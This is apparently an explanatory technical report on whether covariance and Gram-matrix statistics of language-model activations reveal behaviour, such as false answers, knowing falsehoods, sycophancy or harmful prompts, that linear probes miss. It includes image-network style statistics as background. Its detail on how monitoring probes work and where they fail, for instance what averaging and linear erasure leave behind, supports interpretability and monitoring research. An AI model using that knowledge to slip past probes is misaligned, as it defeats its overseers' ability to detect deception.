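# Do second-order activation statistics reveal model behaviour that first-order probes miss?

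## What are first-order and second-order activation statistics?

Activation statistics are numerical summaries of the values inside a neural network while it processes an input. A first-order statistic is linear in those values, and the most common example is their average. A second-order statistic consists of products of pairs of values, so it records which values tend to be large together. Researchers use these statistics to work out what a language model is doing when its output alone doesn't show it, for instance whether it is giving a false answer. Most researchers use first-order statistics. Whether second-order statistics reveal more about a model's behaviour depends a good deal on which values are multiplied and what the products are averaged over.

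### From a text to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activation vector at that layer. Each number in the vector belongs to one neuron, in a loose sense of the word. For a text of T tokens and a layer of d neurons, the activation vectors form a matrix X with T rows and d columns. The models in *Grounding Probes* (2026), a study of how to detect unsupported answers, have between 2,048 and 5,120 neurons per layer.

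A probe is a small classifier or regressor that researchers train on activation vectors to predict a property of the model's behaviour, while the model stays frozen. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues note in *Telling FIBS* (2026) that the best-studied kind is the linear probe, a logistic regression on the vector of one token at one layer. It multiplies each neuron's activation by a learned weight, then adds up the results and a bias b, so the score of a vector x is w·x + b. With weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the vector (2, 2) gets a score of 2.

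A linear probe needs one vector, but a text has a vector for each token. Some researchers use the last token's vector, which carries information from the tokens before it. Others average all the vectors, which is called mean pooling. This gives the same result as scoring each token and averaging the scores, which is how *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) writes the formula. The choice between the last token and mean pooling seems to matter little. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), mean pooling beat the last token on sentiment in all three models, but only by 0.006 to 0.015 AUROC, and no difference was significant after correction for multiple tests. Keeping only the highest-scoring token did worse in every case.

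AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, is the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose a probe for false answers gives two false answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two true answers 0.5 and 0.1. The false answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a false and a true answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe can therefore rank cases well while assigning them badly wrong probabilities, as Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026).

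### Five summaries of one small text

For example, a three-token text might have the activation vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 2) at a layer with two neurons. These vectors are the rows of X. In the table, a semicolon starts a new row of a matrix, and Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped.

| Statistic | Formula | Value for this text |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ = (x₁ + … + x_T) / T | (1, 1) |
| Second-moment matrix | M = XᵀX / T | [5/3, 4/3; 4/3, 5/3] |
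| Covariance matrix | C = M − μμᵀ | [2/3, 1/3; 1/3, 2/3] |
| Correlation matrix | R_ij = C_ij / √(C_ii · C_jj) | [1, 1/2; 1/2, 1] |
| Token Gram matrix | G = XXᵀ | [1, 0, 2; 0, 1, 2; 2, 2, 8] |

The mean is the first-order statistic, and the other four are second-order. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (Hara, Kurita and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between the mean of a text's token vectors and their covariance.

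Each entry of the second-moment matrix is the product of two neurons' activations, averaged over tokens. The off-diagonal entry here is (1·0 + 0·1 + 2·2)/3 = 4/3. The covariance matrix is computed the same way after subtracting each neuron's mean, which reduces this entry to 1/3. The correlation matrix also rescales each neuron to variance one, which makes the entry 1/2. If one neuron's activations all doubled, its covariance with the other neuron would double, but their correlation would stay at 1/2.

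Papers often blur the distinction between M and C. Goodfire's *Covariance-based Sequence Pooling*, a 2026 proposal for summarising the activations of DNA models, uses M, computed without subtracting the mean. The paper acknowledges that "second-order pooling" would be the more precise name, and reports that subtracting the mean brought no improvement. The difference still matters for interpretation because M = C + μμᵀ. A probe on M also has access to products of the means, so it could beat a linear probe on the mean without using any covariance.

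Suppose a second text has activation vectors (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 0). Each neuron takes the same three values as before, but they are paired differently. The mean is still (1, 1) and both variances are still 2/3, but the correlation is −1/2 instead of 1/2. No linear probe on the mean can distinguish the two texts. A probe on the off-diagonal entry of M can, because that entry is 2/3 for the second text and 4/3 for the first. This helps in practice only if the behaviour being probed is correlated with how neurons activate together.

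The classifier in a second-order probe is usually still linear. It multiplies each entry of M by a weight and sums the products, which is the same as averaging xᵀWx over the tokens, where W is the matrix of those weights. The score is therefore linear in M and quadratic in the activations. It contains no products of different tokens' activations, and it ignores token order.

A layer of 5,120 neurons has about 13 million distinct pairs, far more than the number of labelled texts in a typical study, so covariance pooling compresses the activations first. It multiplies X by two learned matrices L and R, each with k columns, and computes (XL)ᵀ(XR)/T, which has only k × k entries. Sarfati and colleagues use this form alongside mean pooling and attention pooling. Attention pooling takes a weighted average of the token vectors, but the weights depend on the activations, so it is not strictly linear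 and does not fit neatly into the first-order or second-order class.

### Why neurons and tokens share their eigenvalues

The token Gram matrix contains the inner products between tokens' activation vectors, so its size depends on the length of the text. It is closely related to the second-moment matrix, because XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same non-zero eigenvalues.

XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same nonzero eigenvalues. If XᵀXv = λv, where v and λ are nonzero, multiplying both sides by X gives XXᵀ(Xv) = λ(Xv). Xv is nonzero, because otherwise λv would be zero, so Xv is an eigenvector of XXᵀ with eigenvalue λ. The same argument works in the other direction, with X and Xᵀ swapped. In the three-token text, XᵀX has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and XXᵀ has eigenvalues 9, 1 and 0. The neuron-side eigenvector for 9 is (1, 1), and multiplying it by X gives (1, 1, 4), the token-side eigenvector for 9.

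The second-moment matrix of a 50-token answer has at most 50 non-zero eigenvalues, even if it has millions of entries, and these can be computed from the 50 × 50 Gram matrix of the tokens. A detector that uses only eigenvalues therefore gets the same non-zero values from either matrix. The eigenvectors differ, because the second-moment matrix records the directions among neurons along which the activations spread but not which token went where, whereas the Gram matrix records how similar the tokens are to one another but not which neurons produced that similarity.

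The identity holds only if both matrices are centred in the same way. In the example, subtracting the mean over tokens changes the eigenvalues of XᵀX from 9 and 1 to 3 and 1. Most of the large eigenvalue came from the average activation rather than the spread around it.

### Averages over what?

So far the average has been over the tokens of one text, which gives each text its own matrix. Goodfire's work and *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (2025) both average this way. The latter treats each neuron's activations across tokens as a time series, and its probe takes the correlation between every pair of series as input.

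Other work averages over many texts. *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD* (Feucht, 2026) describes estimating a layer's covariance matrix from activations gathered over a large collection of text. This gives one matrix for the layer, which describes the model's general behaviour but cannot by itself distinguish one answer from another.

The model can also answer the same question several times. In *INSIDE*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) sample ten answers, take one activation vector from each, and build a ten-by-ten matrix whose eigenvalues measure how much the answers disagree in meaning. They call it a covariance matrix, but it is closer to a Gram matrix of answers, because the centring subtracts from each answer's vector the average over its own neurons and leaves in place whatever all ten answers have in common. Implementations differ. Chen and colleagues use the last token at a middle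 layer, whereas *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that includes their score, averages over the tokens of each answer and by default uses the last available layer.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two detectors of false output, *INSIDE* and LLM-Check, whose scores are easy to confuse. Both take the logarithm of the determinant of a matrix that their authors call a covariance, but LLM-Check builds its matrix from the tokens of a single answer, while *INSIDE* uses several answers. Ten answers that agree with one another would therefore get a low *INSIDE* score even if the activations within each answer were widely scattered.

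Finally, some papers compute statistics over the neurons of a single activation vector. *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) summarises the last token's vector at each layer by its mean, standard deviation, kurtosis (how heavy the tails are) and similar quantities. In the small text above, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/2 across their neurons. These statistics involve squares of activations, but they do not show which neurons are active or which are active together.

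Even with the population fixed, "second-order" can refer to different statistics. *Benchmarking Adult Addressee Classification Across Child- and Adult-Directed Speech Datasets* (2026), a study of speech models, uses the term for both the standard deviation of each dimension, which doubles the length of the mean-pooled vector, and the full covariance matrix. The two example texts above have identical standard deviations, so only the full matrix would separate them.

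### Covariance as evidence and covariance as yardstick

Many methods that are not second-order probes also use covariance. In these methods, researchers estimate it once from reference data and use it to decide how much a difference along each direction should count.

The Mahalanobis distance is the standard example. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) gives it as (h − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ), where h is the activation vector of a new input and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the training data. If Σ is the covariance matrix from the table, a vector that differs from the mean by (1, 1) has a distance of 2, while one that differs by (1, −1) has a distance of 6, although both are the same Euclidean distance from the mean. The two neurons usually rise together, so it is more surprising when one rises and the other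 falls. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) applies this distance to the averaged activations of a response.

The formula is second-order in the narrow algebraic sense, because it multiplies activations in pairs. But it uses only a single averaged vector from the new response and ignores how the response's tokens vary around that average. Kang and colleagues list this distance and the *INSIDE* score under the same heading, internal state examination, though only the *INSIDE* score computes its matrix from the answers being tested.

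A related operation, whitening, rescales and rotates the activation space so that the reference data have equal variance in every direction and no correlations. A linear probe on whitened activations is still a linear probe, because one can fold the transformation into its weights. *Grounding Probes* makes the same point about a simpler rescaling, which standardises each neuron by its spread in the training set. The finished detector is still one dot product with the raw activation vector.

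Knowing the covariance can nonetheless help choose better weights for a linear probe, which remains a first-order probe. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026) sets out the textbook result. Let δ be the difference between the mean activations of two classes and Σ the average covariance within them. If the scores from a probe with weights w are normally distributed in each class, its AUROC is Φ(s/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw). The best weights are w = Σ⁻¹δ. With the covariance from the table and classes whose means differ only in the first neuron, so that δ = (1, 0), the best weights are (2, −1). The second neuron has the same mean in both classes, but subtracting it cancels noise that the two neurons share. This gives an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.81 for a probe that reads the first neuron alone.

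Ying and colleagues use covariance to compare probes. To predict how well a probe trained on one dataset will do on another, they measure its similarity to a probe trained on the second dataset, weighting each direction by how much that dataset's activations vary along it. In all eight conditions they tested, this similarity accounted for at least 93% of the variation in AUROC, whereas ordinary cosine similarity accounted for as little as 6%. A likely reason is that ordinary cosine similarity mostly compares weights that hardly affect the scores, since the activations in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) had fewer than 100 effective dimensions in a space of 8,192. This is good evidence that covariance matters for understanding linear probes, but not that the covariance within a text can be used to tell whether the text is true.

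### Task, truthfulness and intent

"Behaviour" covers several things that a probe might detect. The simplest is the task, meaning what the input asks for and how well the model performs it. For example, *Probing Neural Topology* uses correlations between neurons to predict perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the next token. A probe might also detect truthfulness, which is whether an answer is correct, or intent, which is whether the model means to deceive. Intent is by far the hardest to label because nobody can look up what a model believes.

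Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the difficulty by training their probes, one of which uses covariances, on what they call knowing falsehoods, which are statements the model believes to be false. They say they do not aim to detect deceptive intent. A knowing falsehood is also different from a wrong answer. A model that repeats a common misconception it believes is wrong but has not told a knowing falsehood. A knowing falsehood can even be true, if the model asserts something it mistakenly believes to be false.

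## When does covariance carry information that the mean lacks?

Covariance gives a probe extra information only when two groups of texts differ in how their activations vary together and the means do not already distinguish the groups. Such cases are easy to construct in theory, but it is harder to show that they matter in language models, because a nonlinear probe, or a linear probe at a later layer, can often recover the same information.

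### Same mean, different pairing

Consider two texts of four tokens each, at a layer with two neurons. In text A, both neurons are active only on the first token, so the activation vectors are (1, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 0). In text B, the first neuron is active only on the first token and the second neuron only on the second, so the vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, 0).

| Statistic | Text A | Text B |
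|---|---|---|
| Mean | (1/4, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/4) |
| Variance of each neuron | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| Average product of the two neurons | 1/4 | 0 |
| Covariance | 3/16 | −1/16 |
| Correlation | 1 | −1/3 |

The covariance is 1/4 − 1/16 = 3/16 for text A and 0 − 1/16 = −1/16 for text B. A linear probe on the mean cannot separate the two texts, but a probe that multiplies the neurons' activations before averaging can.

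Goodfire gives a biological version of this example. Many proteins attach to an RNA molecule only where a particular sequence falls inside an unpaired loop. Suppose one direction in activation space marks the sequence and another marks the loop. A molecule with the sequence inside the loop then has the same mean as a molecule with the two in different places, but the protein can attach only to the first. Something similar could happen in a language model, with one direction for confident wording and another for claims the model represents as false. Whether the two occur on the same tokens might matter more than how often each occurs.

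### Same mean, different spread

Classes with the same mean can also differ in the variance of a single neuron. Suppose a neuron's activations are normally distributed around zero, with a standard deviation of 1 in true answers and 2 in false ones. A linear score of one activation has an AUROC of 0.5, because a false answer is as likely to score below a true one as above it.

Squaring the activation helps separate false answers from true ones. Let the false answer's activation be 2Z and the true answer's be Z′, where Z and Z′ are independent standard normal variables. The false answer has the larger square whenever |Z′/Z| is less than 2, which happens with probability (2/π)·arctan 2, or about 0.70. This probability is the AUROC for a single token. Summing the squares over ten independent tokens per answer raises the AUROC to about 0.98.

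The order of squaring and averaging matters. The mean of ten tokens is still centred on zero, and its standard deviation is still twice as large for false answers, so squaring that mean gives only 0.70, the same as a single token. The other nine tokens add nothing because positive and negative activations cancel before the squaring.

The general rule comes from comparing two normal distributions. Let class 1 have mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and class 0 have mean μ₀ and covariance Σ₀. The best score for telling the classes apart is the logarithm of the ratio of their densities. Each log density is −½(x − μ)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) − ½ log det Σ, plus a constant. Subtracting one from the other and collecting terms gives

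xᵀAx + bᵀx + c, with A = ½(Σ₀⁻¹ − Σ₁⁻¹) and b = Σ₁⁻¹μ₁ − Σ₀⁻¹μ₀.

This is the quadratic discriminant, and c is the sum of the terms without x. For the neuron with standard deviations 1 and 2, A is ½(1 − 1/4) = 3/8 and c is −log 2, so the score is positive when |x| exceeds about 1.36.

If the two classes have the same covariance, A is zero and b becomes Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The score is then the linear discriminant, with the same weights Σ⁻¹δ as in the previous section. So for normally distributed activations, a quadratic score can beat a linear one only if the covariance differs between the classes, however strongly the neurons correlate.

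If a text's T tokens are independent, their log ratios add up. The total depends on the text only through T, the mean and the second-moment matrix, so these contain everything a detector could use. Real tokens are neither independent nor normally distributed, but the result shows the assumptions implicit in a second-order probe.

A small text classifier built as an interpretability puzzle stores a feature in this way. It labels short texts for eight properties, such as whether they mention food, a colour or a country. Linear probes on one of its hidden layers, which has 64 neurons, reach an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For the eighth, mention of a country, a linear probe gets 0.49, while a small nonlinear network gets 0.99.

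Food and countries share one direction. The sign of a text's projection onto it indicates food, and the size indicates a country, since texts that mention one have projections close to zero. Squaring the projection detects countries with an AUROC of 0.976, about as good as a quadratic probe on eight principal components. The two labels were statistically independent, so a link between food and countries doesn't explain the result. However, this is a puzzle, and it shows only that a network can store a feature in a variance, not that language models often do. The classifier also has a single activation vector per text, so the variance is across texts rather than tokens.

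### A second-moment probe is an averaged token probe

As the previous section mentioned, a linear readout of the second-moment matrix M equals the average of xᵀWx over the tokens. The derivation takes one line:

Σ_ij W_ij M_ij = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_ij W_ij x_ti x_tj = (1/T) Σ_t x_tᵀWx_t.

The probe is therefore mean pooling applied to a quadratic score for each token. With weights of 1/2 on the two off-diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, a token's score is the product of the two neurons' activations. This product is 1 on the first token of text A and 0 on every other token in both texts, so text A scores 1/4 and the other text scores 0.

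A linear readout of M is equivalent to a mean-pooled network with one hidden layer and squaring as its activation function. If W is symmetric, with eigenvectors u_r and eigenvalues λ_r, then the quadratic step is xᵀWx = Σ_r λ_r(u_r·x)². The probe computes each linear score u_r·x, squares it and weights it by λ_r. In the example, x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

Another nonlinear function would work as well as squaring here. The usual activation function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) equals x₁x₂ on every token of texts A and B. So a fair comparison for a second-moment probe is a nonlinear probe with about the same number of parameters that scores each token and then averages the scores. If this probe does equally well, the gain came from applying a nonlinear function before averaging, rather than from anything specific to covariance.

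Practitioners already use such probes. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that pass each token's activations through a small network before pooling. Its MultiMax probe then keeps the highest-scoring token for each of several learned scores, because an average dilutes harmful content that fills only a small part of a long text. Averaging, rather than linear scoring, removes the difference between texts A and B, so keeping the highest score would separate them even without the network. With the linear score x₁ + x₂, the highest-scoring token gets 2 in text A and 1 in text B.

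The identity holds exactly for M but not for the covariance matrix C. A readout of C also subtracts μᵀWμ, which contains products of different tokens' activations. Computing the correlation matrix also requires dividing by standard deviations. To match a readout of either matrix, a token probe needs a second nonlinear step after pooling.

In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) tested quadratic probes on a large scale, but they averaged the tokens first. They trained the probes to detect harmful prompts in WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training examples, many of them written to evade detection. The bilinear probe computes zᵀWz from the mean vector z, with W restricted to low rank. The polynomial probe adds terms up to the fifth degree, and the MLP is an ordinary small neural network of about the same size. The table gives F1 scores on the test set, in per cent.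 F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that were flagged with the share of flagged prompts that were harmful.

| Model | Linear | Bilinear | MLP | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 88.0 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 85.5 | 84.9 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83.2 | 84.8 | 83.8 | 84.5 |

The largest gain over the linear probe is about 1.5 points, and on Qwen3 the bilinear probe did slightly worse. The gain varies by category, and Oldfield and colleagues found improvements of up to 10% in accuracy for particular categories of harmful prompt. Even so, products of averages seem to add little on this task. Averages of products might still add more, because pooling had already removed the information that distinguishes texts A and B.

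### Could a linear probe find it one layer later?

Layers after the probed one can turn a difference in covariance into a difference in means. Suppose a neuron in the next layer computes ReLU(a + b − 1), where a and b are the two activations in the example. It outputs 1 on the first token of text A and 0 on every other token of either text, so its mean is 1/4 for text A and 0 for text B. A linear probe on that layer's mean activations can therefore separate the texts. If models routinely do this, second-order probes may only recover what a first-order probe could have detected one layer later.

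*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) starts from the same formula, which computes a logical AND when its inputs are 0 or 1. Giving every pair of n features its own neuron would take n(n − 1)/2 neurons. The paper proves that far fewer are enough when n is very large and only a few features are active at once. Each neuron connects to a small random subset of the features and activates when at least two of them are active. To read the AND of two features, a linear probe averages the neurons that connect to both. Other features sometimes activate those neurons, but rarely enough that the error stays small.

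How far this applies to real models is unclear. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, puts the required width on the order of log⁸ d / ε² neurons for d features and an error of ε. For 10,000 features, log⁸ d is about 52 million, slightly more than the number of pairs. The comparison is rough because the bound leaves out constant factors, but the theorem gives little reason to think that a layer of realistic size makes every co-occurrence linearly readable. The survey also describes a case where two features are each linearly readable in a weak sense, but no single layer of this kind can make their AND linearly separable.

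However, a model needs only the pairs that help it predict text, so the objection is serious. If a co-occurrence affects what the model writes, some later layer must compute something from it, and a linear probe may be able to read the result. If it affects nothing, a probe that detects it has found a property of the text rather than of the model's behaviour.

Goodfire argues that averaging loses information about which features occurred together, whatever the model has computed. For example, even if the model marks a sequence as disrupted, the average does not show which sequence or loop was marked. That is true, but a linear probe needs only the combination that matters for its label, and a single neuron can compute that combination. A convincing comparison therefore tests the second-order probe against linear probes at the same layer and at the following layers.

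### What networks learn first

Studies of training give indirect evidence about whether networks turn second-order patterns into usable features. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, found that image classifiers first rely on simple input statistics, such as each class's mean and covariance, and only later on more complicated ones. They showed this in a solvable model of one neuron and in larger convolutional and transformer networks. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) explains that the single neuron's weights first rotate towards the linear discriminant, so covariance initially helps choose better linear weights.

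In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on networks trained on real images. In one experiment, they edited the images of one class so that their mean and covariance matched those of another class. A network that relied only on these statistics should assign the edited images to the other class. Guessing among the ten classes would do so 10% of the time. After about 1,000 training steps, one network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the other class, and this share fell later as the network came to use more complicated patterns.

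Another experiment tested networks on two kinds of artificial images. In one, pixels were drawn independently, which preserved each pixel's distribution but removed the correlations between pixels. The other also preserved the covariances. Accuracy peaked earlier and at a lower level on the images with independent pixels, so the networks used means before covariances.

Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia, a family of language models, learns in the same order. Early in training, the models did best on random text with the right frequencies of single tokens, and somewhat later on text with the right frequencies of adjacent pairs. They also proved that pair frequencies are second moments of the input if the whole text is written as one long vector. Those moments involve products of values at different positions, whereas M involves products of neuron activations at the same position. The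 distinction is less clear at later layers, because each activation vector also carries information from earlier tokens.

The cause of this order is uncertain. *Position* (2026), which argues for studying how models develop during training, suggests that networks may learn frequent patterns first, and that these happen to be simple.

If networks learn to use the covariances of their inputs, their activations probably already encode the results, which supports the later-layer objection. But the evidence is about how inputs vary across the examples of a class, and most of it comes from image classifiers. We can't infer from it how much information remains in how a trained model's activations vary within one text.

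### Erasing the mean and then the covariance

Another approach is to remove the linear information about a label and check what remains. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean. Equal means are sufficient because, for a convex loss, replacing every activation vector with its class mean cannot increase a linear classifier's expected loss. If the class means are equal, this replacement gives every example the same vector, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

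The paper also derives the smallest edit that makes the means equal. With two classes it reduces to

x′ = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ],

where δ is the difference between the class means, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the data. The edit moves each vector along δ, by an amount proportional to its linear discriminant score. Differences between the classes' covariances can survive it.

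Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, extended the theorem to quadratic classifiers, which cannot beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same mean and covariance. They then trained image classifiers on erased data. Removing linear information slowed learning in every architecture, but removing quadratic information had mixed effects. On one version of the CIFAR-10 images, they used the area under the learning curve to measure how hard the images were to learn. For a simple network, the area rose from 7.1 to 8.5 after linear erasure and to 11.4 after quadratic erasure. For ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, linear erasure barely changed it (5.1 to 5.2), while quadratic erasure reduced it to 1.7.

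Quirke and Belrose call this backfiring. Their exact quadratic method applies a different transformation to each class, which can leave traces of the label in more complicated statistics. A powerful network learns to use those traces. The simple network's result suggests that covariances carry useful information about the classes. The ConvNeXt result makes it hard to measure how much, because the eraser both removed and added information.

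Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, tried to erase three concepts from the middle-layer activations of 13 language models: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of a person in a biography, and the safety of a response. After linear erasure, a small nonlinear network still predicted the concept 18.6 percentage points better than always guessing the more common class, averaged over the 39 combinations of model and concept. Also removing the two directions in which the class covariances differed most cut this to 8.9 points.

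So much of the label information can survive the removal of linear information, and much of what survives seems to be in directions where the covariances differ. The fall from 18.6 to 8.9 probably overstates the role of covariance, because deleting a direction also removes any other information along it. The result also varied by concept. Linear erasure was already enough for sycophancy, the only one of the three that is a tendency of the model rather than a property of a text. As in the puzzle classifier, the covariances are across examples, so the experiment does not test variation within a response.

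### The cost of estimating a covariance

A covariance matrix for d neurons has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, against d for the mean. *Capacity of the covariance perceptron* (Dahmen, Gilson and Helias, 2019) compares simple networks that classify sets of time series by their means with networks that classify them by their covariances. In theory, with many inputs and few outputs, the covariance networks could correctly classify up to twice as many random patterns. But this result assumes that each series lasts much longer than the network's responses take to die away, so that the covariances can be measured accurately. A short answer from a language model is far too short to meet that assumption.

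The covariance matrix of a 5,120-neuron layer has roughly 13 million distinct entries, but a 50-token answer supplies only 256,000 activations from which to estimate them. The estimated entries therefore cannot all be independent, and the matrix has low rank. Some correlations will also be large by chance. If the neurons were independent and normally distributed, a typical correlation measured over 50 tokens would be about 0.14 or less in size, but the largest of the 13 million would exceed 0.6.

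Belrose and colleagues had the same problem with images. The covariance matrix for a class of 64 × 64 pixel images has about 150 million entries, and they assembled a dataset with 20,000 images per class partly to estimate it well. Few datasets of true and false answers are that large. Researchers therefore restrict W to low rank, as Oldfield and colleagues do, or use covariance pooling. For 5,120 neurons, a symmetric W needs about 330,000 weights at rank 64, compared with 13 million at full rank. At rank one, the probe is the average square of a single linear score.

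Neighbouring tokens also carry overlapping information. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026) measured the average inner product between activation vectors a given number of tokens apart, after subtracting the overall mean. In Google's Gemma 2 9B language model, this average fell slowly with distance, and more slowly at deeper layers. They attribute this to abstract features, such as the topic, that stay active over long stretches of text. When they removed the most persistent features, the correlations weakened.

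As a result, T tokens count for fewer than T independent samples. If the ten tokens in the example with standard deviations 1 and 2 were two independent values, each repeated five times, the AUROC of the summed squares would fall from 0.98 to 0.80. In a less extreme case, where the correlation between two tokens falls by 10% with each step between them, a 200-token answer would be equivalent to about 11 independent tokens for estimating a mean and a little over 20 for estimating a variance. Subtracting the text's own mean removes the part of this dependence that stays constant throughout the text, but it may also remove some of the signal.

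### Tests for added information

The two worked examples show what different controls can detect. The table gives the AUROC of each score. Shuffling permutes each neuron's activations across the tokens of a text, independently of the other neurons.

| Score | Text A or text B | Standard deviation 1 or 2, ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Linear score of the mean | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Quadratic score of the mean | 0.5 | 0.70 |
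| Average square of each neuron | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Second-moment matrix | 1 | 0.98 |
| Second-moment matrix after shuffling | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Nonlinear token probe, then mean | 1 | 0.98 |

When compared, a covariance probe and a linear probe should have the same input tokens, similar numbers of parameters and equally thorough tuning. If the covariance probe uses a whole response and the linear probe uses only the last token, a gain may come from the extra tokens.

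The nonlinear token probe is the strongest baseline, and in both examples it matches the second-moment matrix. A second-order probe could still perform better in practice if products of neuron activations suit the task, or if it learns better from limited data. That would be a reason to use it, but it would not show that the information was unavailable to the token probe.

Researchers should also try each neuron's variance on its own. This takes d numbers instead of d(d + 1)/2, and if it performs as well as the full matrix, the relations between neurons add nothing. An even simpler control is the average squared length of the activation vectors, which is the sum of the diagonal of M. *Fresh in Memory* (Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger, 2025) ran a similar check on a linear probe that distinguished facts a model had learned earlier in training from those it had learned later. It balanced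 the two groups for activation size, training loss and the model's confidence, and found that none of these fully explained the probe's success.

Shuffling isolates the correlations more directly, because it preserves every neuron's mean and variance within each text. After shuffling, the two active values fall on the same token a quarter of the time in both text A and text B, so no probe can tell the texts apart. It is best to retrain the probe on shuffled training texts before testing it on shuffled test texts. Otherwise, its accuracy may fall merely because shuffled activations differ from its training data.

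Both the variance test and the shuffling test depend on the choice of axes. Along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), scaled to length one, text A has variances of 3/8 and 0, while text B has 1/8 and 1/4, so the difference in correlation between the texts has become a difference in variance. Anyone making a claim about correlations between neurons therefore needs some reason to treat individual neurons as meaningful units.

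The last test is to fit a linear eraser on the training data, apply it to every token, and train the second-order probe on the result. The probe should use C rather than M, because the products of means in M can still differ between the classes. If the second-order probe succeeds on new texts where a linear probe is at chance, it is using information that the linear probe could not use. A failure is harder to interpret, because the eraser also removes any difference in variance along the direction it deletes. In the puzzle classifier, erasing food would probably erase most of the information about countries too.

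## What did Gram matrices and style statistics capture in image networks?

Much of the evidence on second-order activation statistics comes from image networks. Since 2015, researchers have used these statistics to copy textures, repaint photographs in the style of a painting and recognise objects. In an early test, the statistics kept nearly all the information needed to name the object in a picture, although many researchers expected them to describe the picture's texture and leave out what it shows.

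### From pixel statistics to Gram matrices

The vision scientist Béla Julesz conjectured that the joint statistics of a texture's pixels describe it completely. Later researchers replaced pixels with the outputs of hand-designed filters. *Texture Synthesis Using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Gatys, Ecker and Bethge, 2015) replaced the filters with VGG-19, a convolutional network trained to recognise objects.

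A convolutional layer applies the same filters at every position in an image, and the outputs of one filter across all positions form a channel. Channels play the role of neurons here, and positions the role of tokens. If F_ik is the activation of channel i at position k, the statistic is

G_ij = Σ_k F_ik F_jk.

Image researchers call G a Gram matrix. In this report's terms, it is the second-moment matrix multiplied by the number of positions. A token Gram matrix would instead compare positions with one another. Rearranging the positions leaves G unchanged.

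To generate a texture, Gatys and colleagues started from white noise and adjusted its pixels by gradient descent until its Gram matrices matched those of the original at several layers. Matching only the lowest layer gave little more than structured noise. Matching all layers up to the fourth pooling stage gave textures that were almost indistinguishable from the originals, although regular patterns such as brick walls sometimes failed. The method failed completely when the network had random weights, so it depends on what the channels have learned to detect. When they applied it to an ordinary photograph, it preserved small regions but lost their arrangement.

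The following year they extended the method to paintings. The generated image had to match a photograph's activations position by position at one layer, and a painting's Gram matrices at several layers. The result had the layout of the photograph and the colours and brushwork of the painting.

Gram matrices still retain some information about position. One source image had a yellow box near its bottom left corner, and the box reappeared near the same corner in the generated textures. Gatys and colleagues found that some channels are active only along the edges of the image, so the matrix records what occurs near an edge even though it sums over positions. The same could happen in a language model if some neurons encode a token's position in the text.

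### The texture matrices still identify the object

Gatys and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to name the object in an ImageNet photograph from a single layer's Gram matrix, a statistic designed to describe texture. Accuracy rose with layer depth. At the last pooling layer, the correct label was among the classifier's top five predictions for 87.7% of images, compared with 88.6% for VGG-19 itself.

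They argued that this was expected because VGG-19 is trained to classify objects wherever they appear, so its later channels can indicate which objects are present even when their locations are unknown.

The test used the full network as its baseline, not a linear classifier on channel averages, so it does not show that the products of different channels carried the information. VGG-19's activations are never negative, so any channel that is active somewhere has a positive entry on the diagonal of G. A classifier could learn a good deal about the object from the diagonal alone.

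The belief that Gram matrices contain no content information persisted even after the test. *Global Texture Enhancement for Fake Face Detection in the Wild* (2020), which uses them in a fake-face detector, describes the matrix as a summary that "discards the spatial and content information".

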